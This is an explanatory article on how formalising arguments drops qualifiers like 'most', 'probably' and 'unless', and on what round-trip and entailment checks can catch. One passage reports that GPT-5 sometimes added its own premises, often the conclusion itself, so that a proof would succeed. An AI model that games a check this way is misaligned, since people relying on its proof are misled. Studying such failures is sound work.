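# Round-trip and entailment checks for qualifiers lost when arguments are formalised

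## What can be lost when an argument is formalised?

Formalisation is the translation of a statement or argument from ordinary prose into a notation with exact rules. The notation may be a symbolic logic, in which a computer can test whether a conclusion follows, or a plainer standard form that lists numbered premises above a conclusion. Language models can now do this translation, which researchers then call autoformalisation. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) inspected 150 mathematical competition problems that the model Codex had translated for a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. They judged 38 translations perfect and marked 26 as having an inconsistent or missing assumption.

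An assumption lost in formalisation may be only a word or two long. In arguments about medicine, policy or everyday life, the words at risk are qualifiers, which are expressions that limit a claim, such as "most", "probably", "if" and "unless". When the formaliser (the model or person doing the translation) leaves one out, the claim may be strengthened, so that it implies more than the original did, or weakened, so that it implies less.

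Four pieces of notation are enough to follow how this happens, and none of them means "most" or "probably". "For all x" (∀x) means that what comes next is true of every x. "There exists an x" (∃x) means that it is true of at least one. "If P then Q" (P → Q) is false only when P is true and Q is false. "Not P" (¬P) is true exactly when P is false.

### A careless formalisation

Take this argument:

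> Most patients who take the drug will probably recover within a week, unless they are immunocompromised. Ana takes the drug. So Ana will probably recover within a week.

A hurried formaliser might produce the following:

> For all x, if Takes(x) then Recovers(x). Takes(ana). Therefore Recovers(ana).

The formalisation changes "most" to "all". It drops "probably" from both the first premise and the conclusion, along with "within a week" and the exception for immunocompromised patients. It also turns an argument that gave good but fallible support for its conclusion into a deductive proof.

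Most of these changes strengthen the argument, but losing "within a week" weakens it. A patient who recovers after three months satisfies Recovers(x) but not the original wording. The formal version therefore claims too much in some respects and too little in another, so neither version follows from the other.

Restoring the exception breaks the proof. Suppose the formaliser writes "for all x, if Takes(x) and not Immunocompromised(x), then Recovers(x)". Nothing follows about whether Ana recovers, since no premise rules out that she is immunocompromised. The original writer presumed that she is not. The formaliser must either add this unstated premise or admit that the proof fails, and leaving out "unless" is an easy way to avoid the choice. Contract clauses are not hedged arguments, but formalising them can leave a similar gap. In *Know Your Limits*, a 2026 study of language models in legal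 reasoning, models often judged that a clause supported a hypothesis where a strict logical check found that it did not, because the formal version lacked the bridging assumptions. The formalisations remained incomplete or incorrect even when the instructions asked for explicit assumptions.

### Five kinds of loss

| Loss | Original | After formalisation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | The drug may cause headaches. | The drug causes headaches. | Stronger |
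| Changed quantifier | Most nurses had the vaccine. | All nurses had the vaccine. | Stronger |
| Changed scope | If any patient reacts badly, the trial stops. | If every patient reacts badly, the trial stops. | Weaker |
| Dropped condition or exception | The clinic opens every day except on holidays. | The clinic opens every day. | Stronger |
| Lost defeasibility | Her fever has gone, so presumably the infection has cleared. | Whenever a fever goes, the infection has cleared; her fever has gone; so the infection has cleared. | Stronger |

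A hedge is a qualifier that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "suggests". The strongest evidence about how often models drop hedges comes from prose rewriting, discussed below.

A summary can drop a quantifier before anyone formalises the argument. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) concerns summaries that replace a quantified result with a generic, which is a general sentence with no quantifier. For example, "Forty-one of the sixty patients recovered" might become "patients who take the drug recover". The change to the present tense also extends the claim beyond the sample. Anyone who formalises the generic then has to choose a quantifier, and "for all" is usually a bad choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, "birds fly" could remain true even if a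 freak accident left every surviving bird flightless.

The scope of a quantifier, negation or hedge is the part of the sentence it applies to. Once formalised, the two trial rules in the table differ only in the position of a bracket: "for all x, (if Reacts(x) then Stops)" and "if (for all x, Reacts(x)) then Stops". Under the first rule one bad reaction ends the trial, while under the second the trial may continue until every patient has reacted. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists this shift in scope as a translation error, alongside wrong quantifiers and dropped "if" clauses. Changing the order of a negation and a hedge also changes the meaning. If the drug has an even chance of working, "it is not probable that the drug works" is true, but "it is probable that the drug does not work" is false.

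English sometimes leaves the scope of quantifiers open, so two formalisations of a sentence can differ without either being wrong. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gives the example "Every student read a book", which may mean that each student read some book or other, or that there is one book they all read. Both formulas are legitimate, so a checker (whatever judges whether meaning was preserved) would be wrong to reject one merely because its reference formula was the other.

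A formalisation can leave out a condition that the author stated or, more subtly, one that the author left for the reader to supply. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists leaving out part of a statement among the faults of language models. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) give an example of the subtler loss in *Beyond Compilation*, a textbook statement that a nonempty set of square matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. A mathematician takes it for granted that the matrices have inverses, but the formal library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that lacks one. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translated statement but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers scored the translation's faithfulness at 10, 5 and 2 out of ten.

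### Arguments that new information can defeat

Reasoning is defeasible when its premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so that further information may overturn it. Deductive reasoning, by contrast, is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when any others are added. In the argument about Ana, a doctor who learns that she is immunocompromised should withdraw the conclusion of the prose version, but someone who adds Immunocompromised(ana) to the careless formal version can still prove Recovers(ana).

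The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeating information. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, such as Ana being much worse on the sixth day. An undercutting defeater, such as the news about Ana's immune system, is a reason to doubt that the usual link between premises and conclusion holds in this case.

Even a careful formaliser can't keep defeasibility by writing out all the exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for this in the case of laws of nature, and they apply just as well to drugs. The rule would become too cumbersome, and many of the exceptions are ones that nobody has yet met or imagined. "Unless they are immunocompromised" names one exception, but Ana might also vomit up the tablet or catch something else on Wednesday. Lost defeasibility needs its own row in the table because a formaliser can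 keep the stated exception and still turn a presumption into a guarantee.

How much this matters depends on how many real arguments are defeasible. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, considered the old view that good reasoning must be deductively valid "thoroughly discredited". He gave the example of perception, where a wall's looking grey is a good but fallible reason to believe that it is grey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) describes growing support for the view that everyday argument mostly departs from deductive standards, but notes that some philosophers still think deduction is widespread outside specialist circles. Whichever view is right, an argument that contains "most", "probably" and "unless" is defeasible.

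### What a computer can and cannot confirm

One statement entails another when the second is true in every situation where the first is true. Two statements are equivalent when each entails the other (mutual entailment), which means they are true in exactly the same situations.

For formulas, a solver can often settle such questions. A solver is a program that looks for a situation in which given formulas are all true, or shows that there is none. Clark and Katz test two formulas for equivalence by having the solver look for a situation in which one is true and the other false, and the formulas are equivalent if there is none. Given the drug rule with and without its exception, a solver could return a situation with a single patient, who is immunocompromised, takes the drug and does not recover. In that situation, the rule is true with the exception and false without it.

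A solver can only compare formulas with other formulas, though, and the original argument is in prose. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of comparing two texts and classifying whether one entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* set an earlier version of this task, in which systems judged whether the meaning of one text could be inferred from another. Entailment in this task is looser than in logic. Under the standard definition, repeated in NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a text entails a hypothesis if a human reader would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". Someone who reads "Ana will probably recover" could well infer that "Ana will recover" is most likely true. Under this definition, the pair arguably counts as an entailment and the loss of "probably" goes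 undetected, although a particular NLI system may judge the pair differently.

Computers can also check a formula without comparing it with the sentence it is supposed to translate. A parser checks that the formula is grammatical, and a proof assistant checks that it compiles, meaning that its parts fit together, and that a proof of it is valid. The careless version of the drug argument is grammatical, and its proof is valid.

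Zhang and colleagues measured how often a translation into formal code compiles but misstates the original claim. They had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean, a proof assistant, and 87.2% of the translations compiled. Two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7% of the statements as both compiling and faithful. Of the 67 translations that compiled but failed this test, a majority of human reviewers confirmed 54 as unfaithful, so nearly a quarter of all the statements became code that compiled but expressed a different claim. The problem has shrunk for newer models on this kind of material. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a review of 54 rejected translations found only 4 real errors, although nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Textbook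 theorems also seldom contain words like "probably", so success on them is weak evidence that models can translate hedged arguments faithfully.

A valid proof of the right conclusion doesn't guarantee a faithful formalisation either. Kim and colleagues gave two models 303 logic problems in English. When a model wrote the premises and proof in a single pass, the researchers found no sign that it systematically altered the premises to get a proof. But when the models had to commit to the formal premises before proving the conclusion from them, GPT-5 sometimes added premises of its own. In 59 of the 105 cases analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. In Ana's case, that would mean writing Recovers(ana) as a premise and then "proving" it.

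### When the judge reads only the rewritten version

This matters most when someone has to rely on the formal version without seeing the original. That could arise in AI debate, where two debaters argue opposite sides and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs each debater to defend an assigned statement for three rounds without conceding, with the goal of persuading the judge. Suppose another AI system rewrites each side's arguments in standard form to make them easier to assess, and a busy human judge reads only the result.

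A judge given the careless version sees a valid proof that Ana will recover, and may well accept it and end up more certain than the author was. The error can also hurt the author's side. An opponent can win by citing one patient who took the drug and stayed ill, which refutes "for all x, if Takes(x) then Recovers(x)", even though nobody made that claim.

There is good evidence that models lose hedges when they rewrite prose. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. Simple paraphrasing changed the expressed certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and rewriting them as news changed up to 75%. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When told to preserve meaning and certainty, the models raised and lowered certainty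 roughly equally often, but still changed it in around 40% of the scientific rewrites. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model measured them, and the human annotators used to validate it agreed only weakly with one another.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found a similar pattern in clinical documents, where "possible pneumonia" may turn into "pneumonia". When three models were not warned to preserve uncertainty, they removed the original cue from 38% to 45% of the clinical claims they kept, making those claims definite. These rates include denials as well as hedges, since about a third of the claims in the benchmark were plain denials ("no evidence of pneumonia"). The researchers worry particularly about patients and carers, who usually cannot assess the underlying evidence and may take definite wording at face value. A judge who has only the rewritten argument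 may do so for much the same reason.

Neither team tested translation into formulas, so these figures cannot show whether formalisers do better. It would be surprising if they did much better, since the basic notation has no sign for "probably". The judge cannot recover a missing "unless" from the formal version alone. To find it, the judge has to compare that version with the original, either by turning the formula back into prose or by testing whether the two versions entail each other.

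## How does a round-trip check work, and which errors can it see?

A round-trip check turns a formalised argument back into prose, so that a judge can look for a missing "most" or "unless" without reading logic. A longer version of the check formalises the new prose as well and compares the two formulas. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, built a check of the longer kind and labelled its three translations:

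- T1 turns the original prose, x, into a formula, y. This is the formaliser's job.
- T2 turns y back into prose, x'. The model, program or person that does this is the back-translator.
- T3 turns x' into a second formula, y'.

A text round trip stops after T2 and compares the two pieces of prose, x and x'. A formula round trip goes on to T3 and compares the two formulas, y and y'. (Since x now stands for a piece of prose, the patients in the formulas below are p.)

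A human, a language model or an NLI classifier has to compare x with x', and any of them can misread a sentence. A solver can compare y with y' exactly. Neither comparison requires anyone to write a correct formula in advance. This appealed to Amrollahi and colleagues, who worked on Texas traffic and wildlife statutes. Their formal vocabulary had nearly 200 predicates, and they considered it impractical to verify so many formalisations by hand.

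### How a solver compares two formulas

To compare y with y', the solver looks for a situation where one holds and the other fails, which is the same as a situation that makes the formula "not (y if and only if y')" true. If the solver proves that no such situation exists, the check passes. If it finds one, the check fails. The immunocompromised patient in the previous section is an example, because the drug rule held for that patient with its exception and failed without it.

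The check works only if both formulas use the same vocabulary. If T1 writes Recovers(p) and T3 writes GetsBetter(p), the solver treats these as unrelated predicates and reports a difference that English speakers would not recognise. Amrollahi and colleagues avoided this by giving every translation the same schema, a fixed list of the predicates and functions it may use. A solver may also fail to reach a verdict, and the researchers counted the few rules where that happened as not equivalent.

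### Why a formula round trip passes a dropped qualifier

Take the careless formalisation of the drug rule, and suppose that T2 and T3 then do their work perfectly.

1. T1 reads "Most patients who take the drug will probably recover within a week, unless they are immunocompromised" and writes "for all p, if Takes(p) then Recovers(p)".
2. T2 receives that formula, without the original sentence, and writes "Everyone who takes the drug recovers".
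3. T3 receives only this new sentence and writes "for all p, if Takes(p) then Recovers(p)".
4. The solver compares the two formulas, finds them equivalent and passes the formalisation.

All four losses happened in step 1, and nothing after step 1 could reveal them. Amrollahi and colleagues require each translation to be stateless, which means that the calls share no memory. Without this rule T3 could simply copy y, and the test would be worthless. But the rule also leaves x with no route to y' except through y. In symbols, y' = T3(T2(y)), and x does not appear on the right-hand side. Language models vary from run to run, so it is more accurate to put the point in terms of probability:

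> P(pass | x, y) = P(pass | y)

Once T1 has produced y, the chance of passing does not depend on x. Suppose a second author wrote "Everyone who takes the drug recovers". T1 gives both authors the same formula. The formula is faithful to the second author's sentence but claims much more than the first author did, and the check is equally likely to pass it in both cases.

Suppose, for illustration, that T1 is faithful for 70 sentences out of 100, and that T2 and T3 return a formula equivalent to y 90% of the time, whether or not y is faithful. Then 63 of the 70 faithful formulas pass, and so do 27 of the 30 unfaithful ones. Of the 90 formulas that pass, 63 (70%) are faithful, the same rate as before the check, so in this example a pass is no evidence that a formula is faithful.

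Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with an example in which T1 silently drops part of a rule, T3 reproduces the omission from the back-translation, and the check passes "despite both being wrong". But T3 makes no mistake in such a case, since it correctly translates the sentence it receives. The better T2 and T3 are, the more reliably the check passes a formula from which T1 has dropped something.

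A later translation might guess the missing qualifier and put it back, but nobody should rely on this. For instance, if the schema includes the predicate Immunocompromised, T3 might add the exception, and a model that had memorised the Texas statutes might restore a condition. The formulas would then differ and the check would rightly reject y, but only because T2 or T3 had added something that its input didn't contain.

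The procedure uses the original again only after a failure. When the solver finds a difference between the formulas, the system that Amrollahi and colleagues built has a language model examine x, y, x' and y' in turn and identify the first translation that went wrong. This examination may well reveal that y lacks an "unless". But if T1 drops a qualifier and the formulas still agree, the examination doesn't happen.

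### What a failed loop means

A check can go wrong by passing a formalisation that has lost a qualifier (a miss) or by rejecting a faithful one (a false alarm). The table shows what happens when one of the three translations drops the exception from the drug rule and the other two are faithful.

| Faulty translation | Text round trip | Formula round trip |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | x' lacks the exception, so the checker can notice the loss | y and y' both lack it: a miss |
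| T2 | x' lacks the exception although y has it: a false alarm | y' lacks it although y has it: a false alarm |
| T3 | T3 plays no part | y' lacks it although y has it: a false alarm |

In every row the formula round trip gives the wrong verdict on y. Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement between the formulas "necessary but not sufficient" for a correct formalisation. It is not sufficient, but it is not necessary either, because a faithful y is only guaranteed to lead to a matching y' when T2 and T3 are faithful too. Their small human study has counterexamples, since an annotator judged 8 of 11 formalisations faithful although the loop had failed. Agreement is necessary only for the whole chain of translations to preserve meaning.

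Even that claim holds only if the prose is unambiguous. With "Every student read a book", from the previous section, T1 might formalise one reading, T2 might turn the formula back into the same English sentence, and T3 might formalise the other reading. The solver will then report a difference, although each translation is defensible.

The appendix to the 2022 study by Wu and colleagues happens to contain both steps of a failed round trip. It starts with a correct formula from the library of the proof assistant Isabelle, which states Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: if a continuous function maps a nonempty, compact, convex set in ordinary Euclidean space into itself, it leaves at least one point where it was. Codex translated this into English but lost "nonempty" and the restriction to Euclidean space. Elsewhere in the study, Codex formalised the same English sentence and lost the condition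 that the function maps the set into itself, which made the result false. (Adding 2 to every number between 0 and 1 is a continuous function, and it leaves no number where it was.) Comparing the two formulas would have indicated an error, even though the library's formula was correct.

A formula round trip directly tests T2 and T3, so it is a good way to measure how well a model translates. Karia and colleagues (2025) use it for this, starting from computer-generated formulas so that each formula serves as its own reference. Amrollahi and colleagues distinguish their method from this one because theirs begins with a human-written sentence. But once T1 has run, the loop also uses y as the reference.

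### What unstable translations can show

Passing the loop could still be indirect evidence that T1 was faithful. Some sentences are hard to translate in any direction, and when T1 gets one wrong, it may produce a tangled formula that T2 or T3 also gets wrong. In the invented example above, suppose that only 60% of unfaithful formulas pass the loop, while 90% of faithful ones still do. Then 18 of the 30 unfaithful formulas and 63 of the 70 faithful ones pass, so a formula that passes has a 78% chance of being faithful, up from 70%. Something like this may explain why, in the Texas study, an NLI model found more signs of changed meaning among rules that failed the loop than among those that passed.

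Amrollahi and colleagues found four recurring difficulties in the 26 rules that none of their repair methods could fix. Some rules needed a predicate that the schema lacked, so T1 and T3 chose different substitutes. Others had nested "and" and "or" conditions, and others had a numerical threshold that depended on something else. The last group had exceptions, which T2 tended to restate as positive rules and T3 then encoded with the opposite meaning. In the drug example, T2 might turn "unless they are immunocompromised" into "the drug is for patients with healthy immune systems", which T3 might then encode as something quite different.

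This evidence is weakest for dropped qualifiers. A formaliser who muddles an exception produces a complicated formula that may well fail the loop, but one who leaves the exception out produces "for all p, if Takes(p) then Recovers(p)", which is about as easy to translate as a formula can be. The careful version, which keeps the exception, has more that can go wrong in T2 and T3. Where qualifiers are involved, careless formalisations could therefore pass more often than careful ones, and a pass would then be weak evidence against faithfulness. This is a prediction from how the check works, not a measured result. The effect should be especially strong for hedges, because the schemas that Amrollahi and colleagues print list things like vehicles, speeds and protected animals, and a formaliser who finds no predicate for "probably" can easily leave it out.

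### Three back-translations of the drug argument

In a text round trip the original is one of the two texts, so the checker at least has a chance of finding what T1 lost. How good a chance depends on the back-translator. Here is the careless formalisation of the whole argument again:

> For all p, if Takes(p) then Recovers(p). Takes(ana). Therefore Recovers(ana).

A literal back-translator adds nothing and leaves nothing out:

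> Everyone who takes the drug recovers. Ana takes the drug. Therefore Ana recovers.

Comparing this with the original exposes every loss, including the change from "most" to "everyone" and the missing exception. A careful human with both texts should find them quickly, although an automatic checker might not.

Literal back-translations can also cause false alarms. In the Texas study, they often repeated predicate names word for word and were wordier than the statutes. According to Amrollahi and colleagues, their NLI model treated the extra words as extra restrictions, even when the formalisation was faithful.

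A charitable back-translator writes what a sensible author would have meant:

> Patients who take the drug generally recover. Ana is taking it, so she should recover.

The back-translator added "generally" and "should", which match nothing in the formula, because hardly anyone would claim that a drug works for every patient. The result looks like a fair abridgement of the original, since "generally" is close to "most" and also seems to leave room for exceptions. A checker might object to the missing time limit but could easily pass the rest. However, the formula still begins "for all p", so an opponent can refute it with one patient who stayed ill.

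A formula round trip would probably not help here. T3 would receive "generally", for which the basic notation has no sign, and would likely write "for all" again. If the formal language could express "most", T3 might use it, and the check would then reject the formula. In that case, the back-translator's charitable wording, which caused the text comparison to miss the loss, would accidentally have made it detectable with the solver.

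It is an open question how often language models are charitable in this way with hedged arguments. The nearest evidence is how Wu and colleagues graded back-translations. An Isabelle expert chose 38 formal theorems, lemmas and definitions, and Codex translated them into English. The researchers judged 36 reasonably coherent and 29 more or less correct. Codex did much better on this task than when formalising competition problems, but the standard was also more relaxed, because the researchers assumed that a human reader would supply the obvious context and "correct mistakes when the intended meaning is obvious".

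One of the mistakes they considered acceptable was a lost condition. The formal statement required two points to lie in a connected region that a closed curve does not enter. Codex wrote instead that the points were "in the same connected component of the plane", which is true of any two points in the plane. Here the charity came from the people reading the translation rather than from the back-translator, but the effect was the same, because a translation that had lost a condition still counted as acceptable.

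Results on theorems probably understate the problem for hedged arguments. A back-translator has little reason to soften "for all" in mathematics, where it is normal, but is more likely to soften an unqualified "everyone" in medicine or policy, where it looks like a mistake. Back-translation by fixed rules would prevent this, though it has other drawbacks.

A back-translator that drops qualifiers causes a different problem. Suppose T1 keeps the exception for immunocompromised patients, but T2 translates the formula back as "Everyone who takes the drug recovers". The checker finds no exception in T2's sentence and rejects the formula, even though the formula contains it.

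Codex made an error of this kind with the central limit theorem. In its basic form, the theorem concerns independent random quantities that all have the same probability distribution. As more of them are added, their sum, suitably scaled, approaches a bell curve. The formal version in the test explicitly included the same-distribution condition. Codex's English kept the independence, the mean of zero and the shared variance but omitted that condition, which Wu and colleagues counted as a major error.

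Without the condition, the theorem is false. Suppose the nth quantity equals n or −n, with probability 1/(2n²) each, and is otherwise 0. Every quantity then has mean 0 and variance 1. But the chance of a nonzero value falls so fast that, with probability 1, only finitely many of the quantities are nonzero. The sum eventually stops changing, so the scaled sum shrinks to 0 instead of approaching a bell curve.

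If the test had started from a correct textbook statement, a text round trip would have shown the condition missing and cast doubt on a formula that contained it. Someone who reads logic can check the formula for the condition, but a judge who needs the back-translation can't.

### Earlier experience with surveys and machine translation

Researchers who use questionnaires in several countries met these problems long before anyone formalised arguments with language models. In *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, Brislin (1970) had 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, representing ten languages, translate or back-translate six essays that varied in subject and difficulty. Brislin also considered five criteria for deciding whether a translation was equivalent to its source.

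Back-translation later became a standard step in adapting health questionnaires. UCSF (2010) summarises guidelines by Beaton and colleagues that require a back-translator who has not seen the original survey. This rule serves the same purpose as stateless translation, because a back-translator who remembers the original could reproduce it even from a faulty translation. But the rule does not prevent charity, because a back-translator who has not seen the original can still guess what the author probably meant.

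Besides back-translation, the guidelines call for at least two independent translations out of the original language, with an expert committee and a trial run afterwards. Comparing independent translations can catch errors that a round trip through a formula misses, because each translator works from the original. For example, if one formaliser keeps "unless" and another drops it, comparing their formulas will show the difference.

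Back-translation hides some errors. *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, by the translation company cApStAn, gives the example of a language with formal and informal words for "you". A translator may choose the wrong one, but both come back into English as "you". cApStAn also observes that literal translations tend to score well on back-translation even when respondents in different countries are in effect answering different questions. It bases this observation on practical experience, not an experiment.

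Both problems have close parallels in formalisation. In the matrix example from the previous section, the formal library assigned an "inverse" even to matrices that have none. A back-translator would naturally render the library's term as "inverse", which would hide the difference. Word-for-word translation can also hide a scope error. Suppose that T1 turns "If any patient reacts badly, the trial stops" into "if (for all p, Reacts(p)) then Stops", the weaker rule from the previous section. People often read "for all" aloud as "for any", so a back-translator might well write "If any patient reacts badly, the trial stops", which would match the original exactly even though the formula is wrong.

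Round-trip checks appealed to people evaluating machine translation because they didn't require anyone who knew the other language. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested them on free online translators in two experiments and found that they predicted neither a system's overall quality nor how well a given text would translate. Later writers cite his work for the objection that a faithful round trip doesn't guarantee a faithful intermediate translation.

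Part of the trouble was how researchers compared the texts. Early studies often used BLEU, a score based on the runs of words that two texts share, which penalises harmless rewording. In *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, Moon, Cho and Park (2020) instead compared embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that language models produce. Their scores matched human judgments better than those of any earlier entry to a 2019 competition in estimating translation quality. They also found that the choice of back-translator made little difference. This eases the worry about bad back-translators more than the worry about ones that repair mistakes, because several good systems could all repair the same mistakes.

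Others have had mixed results. Crone, Power and Weldon took a similar approach in *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021). Their method performed worse than the best existing ones, though they thought it might work for some language pairs. *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation* (Kopanov and Atanasova, 2026) reports that round-trip scores agreed weakly with human judgments for English and German and moderately for English and Chinese. It also describes a 2023 study by Zhuo and colleagues, which found that round-trip scores do track the quality of the outward translation after controlling for copying. When a system copies a difficult word instead of translating it, the word comes back intact and the round trip looks perfect, even though the outward translation failed.

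A formaliser can also copy the original wording into a predicate's name. "For all p, if Takes(p) then ProbablyRecoversWithinAWeek(p)" translates back into prose with its hedge and time limit intact. But a solver treats the long name only as a label, with no logical connection to recovery, probability or weeks. The formula would pass both a text round trip and a formula round trip, although the hedge plays no part in the reasoning. Amrollahi and colleagues adopted schema rules that discourage this, under which each predicate should stand for a single concept and its name should leave out qualifiers and numerical thresholds.

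Kopanov and Atanasova's own experiment also shows that stability proves little. They sent 200 English passages through other languages and back ten times. The results stayed fluent but lost meaning, and one pattern was convergence on a fixed point, where another round trip no longer changes the text. The measured losses may be too high because the main metric also penalised legitimate paraphrases. Still, a text at its fixed point would pass any check that, like a formula round trip, compares it only with the result of its next round trip, however far it had drifted from the original.

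Despite this history, round trips are back in use for testing language models. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) have models translate English texts into 29 languages and back, then use a panel of language models from three providers to compare the English versions. They checked the panel against professional annotators, and they cite earlier evidence that the quality of a round trip correlates with the quality of the one-way translation. This may be enough for ranking models, because a benchmark averages over many texts and can tolerate some missed errors. A judge with one formalised argument needs to know whether its author wrote "unless", and the correlation is much less useful for that.

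## What does each direction of an entailment check catch?

An entailment check tests whether the original and the formal version follow from each other. Each direction catches a different kind of error. We can tell these errors apart by looking at which situations a claim rules out. A claim is stronger when it rules out more situations. For example, "Everyone who takes the drug recovers" rules out any situation where someone takes the drug and stays ill.

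If the original does not entail the formal version, the formaliser has added something, because there is at least one situation in which the original is true and the formal version is false. If the formal version does not entail the original, part of the author's claim is missing, because there is at least one situation in which the formal version is true and the original is false.

This gives two tests:

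- The strengthening test asks whether the original entails the formal version. If it does not, the formal version claims something that the original doesn't guarantee.
- The weakening test asks whether the formal version entails the original. If it does not, the formal version leaves out something that the author claimed.

A formula that has lost a qualifier usually fails the strengthening test, because most qualifiers limit a claim and deleting one makes the claim stronger. For example, "unless they are immunocompromised" exempts some patients from the drug rule, so a formula without it applies the rule to those patients too.

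The Texas study appears to mislabel the two directions. Amrollahi and colleagues want the original rule x and its back-translation x′ to entail each other, describing the two halves as "x entails x′ (nothing lost)" and "x′ entails x (nothing spuriously added)". Suppose x is "the driver must stop and signal" and x′ is "the driver must stop". Then x entails x′ even though the duty to signal is lost. If x′ is "the driver must stop, signal and sound the horn", then x′ entails x even though the duty to sound the horn is added. So "nothing added" belongs with "x entails x′", and "nothing lost" belongs with "x′ entails x". The published labels are correct only if "lost" refers to limiting phrases instead of claims. A rule with an exception doesn't entail the same rule without it, so in that case a failure of "x entails x′" does mean that a phrase is missing.

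A checker that runs only one of the tests will miss every error of the other kind. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, make this point about theorems formalised in Lean. Their method checks a formal theorem against statements it should imply and statements that should imply it. A formal theorem that is stronger than the intended one still implies all the expected consequences, so checking for them cannot reveal the strengthening. One remedy, also included in the paper's printed procedure, is to test statements that should not follow. For example, "Immunocompromised patients who take the drug recover" should not follow from the drug rule, so a proof of it from the careless version shows that the exception is missing.

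### Six cases

| Original | Formal version, in words | Does the original entail the formal version? | Does the formal version entail the original? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most nurses had the vaccine. | All nurses had the vaccine. | No | Yes | Strengthened |
| Most nurses had the vaccine. | At least one nurse had the vaccine. | Yes | No | Weakened |
| Everyone who takes the drug recovers, unless they are immunocompromised. | Everyone who takes the drug recovers. | No | Yes | Strengthened |
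| The drug probably works. | The drug works. | No | Yes | Strengthened |
| Every student read a book (perhaps different books). | There is one book that every student read. | No | Yes | Strengthened |
| Every student read a book (the same one). | Every student read some book or other. | Yes | No | Weakened |

Some of these results depend on an extra premise. "All nurses" entails "most nurses" only if there are nurses. In the basic notation, "for all x, if Nurse(x) then Vaccinated(x)" is true of a hospital with no nurses, but "most nurses had the vaccine" is not. A strict checker would therefore also report a weakening, unless it were given the premise that nurses exist.

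"The drug works" doesn't strictly entail "the drug probably works" either, since a drug can work even when the evidence is against it. The table compares the two statements for someone who accepts the formal version outright, and anyone who is certain that the drug works must also think that it probably works.

The table also depends on reading "unless they are immunocompromised" as leaving open what happens to those patients. Some exceptions also specify what happens in the excluded cases. For example, "the clinic opens every day except on holidays" normally means that it is shut on holidays. On that reading, "the clinic opens every day" contradicts it, so both tests fail.

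The careless drug rule fails both tests for a different reason. It lacks both the time limit and the exception. The two failures show an error in each direction, but someone still has to find the wording that caused them.

### When a dropped hedge weakens a claim

Losing a hedge doesn't always strengthen a claim. Compare these instructions to a regulator:

> If the drug probably works, approve it.

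> If the drug works, approve it.

A regulator can act only on what the evidence establishes, and evidence that a drug works is also evidence that it probably works. The hedged rule, which requires approval for drugs that probably work, therefore covers every drug the unhedged rule covers, as well as drugs shown only to probably work. Dropping "probably" weakens the rule, so the formula passes the strengthening test but fails the weakening test.

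Dropping a hedge can strengthen or weaken a claim, depending on where the hedge is. Strengthening the "then" part of a conditional strengthens the whole conditional, but strengthening the "if" part weakens it, because the rule now applies in fewer cases. Negation also reverses the effect. "It is not true that most patients recovered" becomes weaker if "most" changes to "all", since a single patient who stayed ill would make the new version true. A checker that only looks for missing hedges might detect that "probably" is gone, but it has to test the whole sentence to determine whether the claim became stronger or weaker.

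### Premises and conclusions

The check also has to account for whether a sentence is a premise or the conclusion. Strengthening a premise keeps a valid argument valid, because the stronger premise entails the old one. Weakening the conclusion also keeps it valid, because the old conclusion entails the weaker one. Either change can also make an invalid argument valid.

The change from "most" to "all" did this to a premise in the argument about Ana. As an example of a weakened conclusion, suppose an author describes one patient who took a drug and recovered, and concludes that most patients who take it recover. The argument is poor, but if the formaliser writes the conclusion as "there exists a patient who takes the drug and recovers", the formal conclusion follows at once. The same change from "most" to "some" in a premise would make a proof harder to find.

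Suppose a proof assistant has accepted the formal proof. To show that the original argument is valid too, the checker needs every link in this chain:

> original premises → formal premises → formal conclusion → original conclusion

Each arrow means "entails", and the proof assistant has confirmed the middle one. The strengthening test on the premises checks the left-hand arrow, and the weakening test on the conclusion checks the right-hand arrow. If both of these arrows hold, the original premises entail the original conclusion, even if the formal premises are weaker than the originals or the formal conclusion is stronger.

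The premises of a defeasible argument, such as the one about Ana, do not guarantee its conclusion, so at least one entailment in the chain must fail. If a formal version has a valid proof, then a formal premise is stronger than the original, the formal conclusion is weaker than the original, or the formaliser has added a premise. A deductive proof of an argument containing "most" and "probably" is therefore a reason to check the formalisation more closely.

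In longer arguments, a sentence is often both the conclusion of one step and a premise of the next. Suppose the author continues, "Ana will probably recover within a week, so the ward can probably give away her bed." Dropping "probably" from the sentence about recovery makes the first step harder to prove and the next one easier. To avoid both errors, the original sentence and its formalisation must entail each other.

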